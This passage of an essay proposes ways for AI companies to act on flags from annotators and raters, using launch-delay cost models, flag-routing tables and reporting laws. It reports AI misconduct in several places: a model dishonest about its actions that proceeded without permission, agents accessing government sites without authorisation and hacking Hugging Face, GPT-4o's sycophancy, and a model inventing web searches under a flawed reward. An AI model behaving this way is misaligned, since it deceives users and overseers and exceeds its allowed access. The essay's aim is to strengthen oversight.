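Liker and Meier advise against installing a cord until someone is available to answer it. The blog gives a firsthand account of a hospital that sent its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox, or to a phone that sometimes went to voicemail.

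An AI company could copy the fixed position in its training runs. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the model from which a run can resume. When a rater reported one of a few predefined events, such as obscene answers to innocent prompts, the system would alert an engineer. If the engineer hadn't dealt with the flag by the next checkpoint, the run would pause automatically. The 2019 run would have stopped while everyone slept, provided a labeler had seen the output and had a way to flag it. An unnecessary pause would waste some computing time but lose no training progress. To keep one careless rater from pausing a run repeatedly, the company could require flags from two people working separately.

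### Why people don't stop unsafe work

People who have the right to stop work often don't use it. On 6 August 2012, a pipe was leaking at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Chevron's policy allowed anyone to stop unsafe work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) found that some of those present said managers should shut the unit down but never formally used their authority. One employee told investigators, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself." The unit kept running while workers removed insulation from the leaking pipe, which then ruptured and caught fire. Six employees had minor injuries, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment in the following weeks. The board's *Status Change Summary* lists reluctance to use the authority among the contributing causes.

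Workers at the same refinery had stopped jobs over skipped steps, bad weather and missing protective equipment. They found it harder when stopping meant shutting down a whole unit and a manager was calling the job an emergency. An annotator would probably also find it easier to hold back a batch of bad data than to object to a launch.

The board also cites a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they observed. They worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, and they doubted that they could stop the work.

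*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a three-month study of a water company, during which a researcher rode along with six repair crews. The crews often abandoned jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. They saw this as finding the best way to get the job done, not as a decision about safety. Written procedures rarely made them stop, because the next crew would have had to follow the same procedures.

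This is a small study of one company, but it suggests that annotators would more readily use a button marked "pass to a specialist" than one marked "stop". The contractor who objected to Google's limits on skipping had valued it as a way to pass work to a specialist. The button would also need a space for the annotator's reason, and someone to read it. Havinga and colleagues warn that formal stop-work policies can turn the right to stop work into a duty and give the company someone to blame after an accident.

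### When a flag should delay a launch

A launch decision compares two costs. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a flag is right, $H$ the harm that delaying would avoid if it is, and $C$ the cost of the delay. The company should delay if:

$$\pi H > C$$

Suppose a faulty update would do $10 million of harm before the company could withdraw it, and cancelling the update would cost $3 million in lost work and benefits to users. Cancelling then makes sense only if the update is more than 30% likely to be faulty. In the earlier example, where testers objected to half of all sound updates, an update they objected to had a 15% chance of being faulty, so by this rule the company should launch it despite their objection.

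But it can also pause for a few days and investigate. Suppose a pause costs $k$, the investigation finds a real fault with probability $d$, and it wrongly condemns a sound update with probability $f$. If the company cancels whatever the investigation condemns, pausing is better than launching immediately when:

$$\pi d(H-C) > k+(1-\pi)fC$$

The left side is the expected saving from faults the investigation catches. The right side is the cost of the pause plus the expected cost of cancelling sound updates. The table is based on a pause costing $200,000, an 80% chance of catching a real fault and a 5% chance of cancelling a sound update.

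| Chance that the flag is right | Expected cost of launching now | Expected cost of pausing first | Cost of cancelling now | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | $3 million | Launch |
| 15% | $1.5 million | $1.0 million | $3 million | Pause |
| 47% | $4.7 million | $2.3 million | $3 million | Pause |
| 70% | $7.0 million | $3.3 million | $3 million | Cancel |

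With these figures, pausing has the lowest expected loss whenever the flag is between about 6% and 62% likely to be right. The company therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of $\pi$, which few companies could make for a vague complaint.

Pausing helps less if nobody knows what to look for. If the investigation had only a 30% chance of finding the fault, the flag would need about a 16% chance of being right to justify the pause, so the 15% flag would fall just short. Examples in a report help because they give engineers something to test. A three-day pause before the GPT-4o launch would have lasted until Sunday 27 April, the day OpenAI realised from real use that something was wrong.

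The rule can also lead to bad decisions. A company that counts only its own losses will set $H$ too low, because users bear most of the harm from dangerous advice. But if $H$ is $10 billion, even a 1 in 1,000 chance would justify cancelling, and hardly any launch could go ahead. A company facing harm on that scale needs better ways to investigate, since a flag alone can't show whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

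### What OpenAI promised after GPT-4o

Before the sycophantic update, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as formal reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good.

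The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, which would help raters and users know when to look for changes.

The clearest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch came in September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The model was more capable than its predecessors, but it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays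 latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

Deception was one of the problems OpenAI had promised would block a launch, so the decision fits the first promise. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep the second, because the model also did badly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. The harder case would be a model that scores well but that several testers distrust, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI may have held back a model like that without announcing it.

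OpenAI had also paused training its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports serious concern among researchers at AI companies. A source told Axios that attitudes to safety began to shift after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. These reports credit researchers with raising the alarm and don't mention annotators.

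### Who reads a flag, and how soon

Annotators' flags need a named reader and a deadline at every stage. X's safety teams had trouble finding out which group at xAI to contact about Grok. The table is a proposal, and its deadlines depend on how much time is left to act.

| Stage | Likely reporter | Trigger | First reader | Time limit for a first decision | Strongest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
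| Data labelling | Annotator writing or labelling examples | Instructions that reward bad answers, or one error throughout a batch | Engineer responsible for the data | Two working days, and before training uses the batch | Quarantine the batch |
| Preference rating | Contract rater | A defined event, or a serious fault in every answer shown | Engineer on duty for the training run | The next checkpoint | Pause the run |
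| Red-teaming | Red-teamer | A harmful result that an ordinary user could also get | Safety researcher | One day | Block release until someone fixes it |
| Pre-release testing | Staff tester or member of a rater panel | A change for the worse from the previous version | Someone outside the team launching the model | Before the launch decision | Postpone or cancel the launch |
| Review of live use | Reviewer of real conversations | Signs of harm, or a habit that is spreading | Incident engineer on duty | One hour for possible harm, otherwise one day | Restore the previous version |

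The first person to read a flag doesn't need the authority to take the strongest action, but must be able to reach someone who has it. For most flags, the reader will only need to explain an instruction or link the flag to a known fault. If the earlier team of 500 raters files 10 flags in a normal week, one person could handle them alongside other work, though colleagues would have to take turns covering nights.

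Before a launch, whoever decides whether to go ahead should reply in writing to every open flag. If they launch anyway, one sentence explaining why is enough. After a year, the company could check what share of the flags it overruled were right and use that to estimate $\pi$ in future decisions.

Companies still need people to report failures after release, even with automated monitors running. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents may differ from the faults annotators notice, but a company that relied on automated alerts alone would have learned of the ones people reported later, if at all.

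### Following one report

Suppose a rater is comparing two answers for tone. Both describe a web search for a shop's opening hours, but the log beside them contains no search. The rater picks the friendlier answer, as the task requires, then flags the item and notes that neither search is in the log. The platform stops the task's timer and leaves the item out of the rater's quality score.

The flag goes to the engineer on duty, who runs the same prompt 100 times each on the model in training and the released version. The new model invents a search in 31 answers and the old one in 4. The engineer pauses the run at the next checkpoint. Colleagues find that a new reward has been favouring answers that mention checking the facts, whether or not the model checked anything. They correct the reward and resume from a checkpoint saved before the model began inventing searches.

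That afternoon the rater gets a message through the platform, which hides the rater's name from the engineer and the exchange from the vendor. It says that the rater was right, the model invented a search in 31 of 100 attempts, and the company has paused training to find the cause. A second message two weeks later says that engineers have changed the training and will test for the problem before release. Neither message reveals much that the rater couldn't already see.

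If the engineer hadn't been able to reproduce the fault, the reply should have said so and asked whether the rater had seen other examples. Such a reply takes a few minutes to write, and without one the rater may conclude that reporting is pointless, as the Ugandan health worker did about drug reactions.

The report is also useful at later stages. Red-teamers try to make the model falsely claim other actions, such as sending an email. Pre-release testers give the model 1,000 prompts and compare its claims with the logs. It now falsely claims to have searched in 6% of answers, compared with 4% for the old version, a gap that chance could just about explain. Because the fault is now small, the company launches the model, lists the fault among the known limitations and has a monitor count how often it occurs. If the count rises sharply, the engineer on duty can restore the old version.

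### When a company has to tell the government

The main AI laws wouldn't require developers to report the invented searches, because their reporting duties mostly begin when someone has suffered serious harm. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened.

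Sidhu and colleagues point out one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. A person reading an agent's transcript could be the first to notice such deception, before anyone is hurt. But the clause doesn't apply to behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, so it would exclude much of what red-teamers find. It also wouldn't cover a model that misleads a user about a web search.

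New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to much greater harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU AI Act also leaves out near misses. Its deadline is 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

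A high threshold is reasonable for a legal duty, but it means the authorities usually hear about a fault after the best time to fix it. Even a prompt report might not stop a launch in California. LawAI notes that the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. A company could voluntarily include the number of flags its annotators raised, how many it confirmed and what it did about them. Officials would then learn something about weak signals without having to judge each one.

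### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work within AI companies could see annotators' reports much sooner. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto them.

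OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These evaluators have no batch to deliver and don't assign tasks, so they could be good recipients for reports that annotators don't want to send to the company or the vendor, such as a complaint that the client seems to want harmful content. With enough access to logs and model versions, they could check a report themselves, which would be harder for the independent cross-company receiver proposed earlier. METR works with both companies, so it might notice the same fault in both their models, though confidentiality terms could prevent it from telling either company about the other's.

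It is unclear whether any public document gives the evaluators this role. For that, they would need a way for annotators to contact them, an exemption from the vendors' confidentiality agreements and, at OpenAI, a scope that includes such reports. Anthropic's six evaluators couldn't read every flag from thousands of annotators, but they could start with the flags that the company overruled before a launch.
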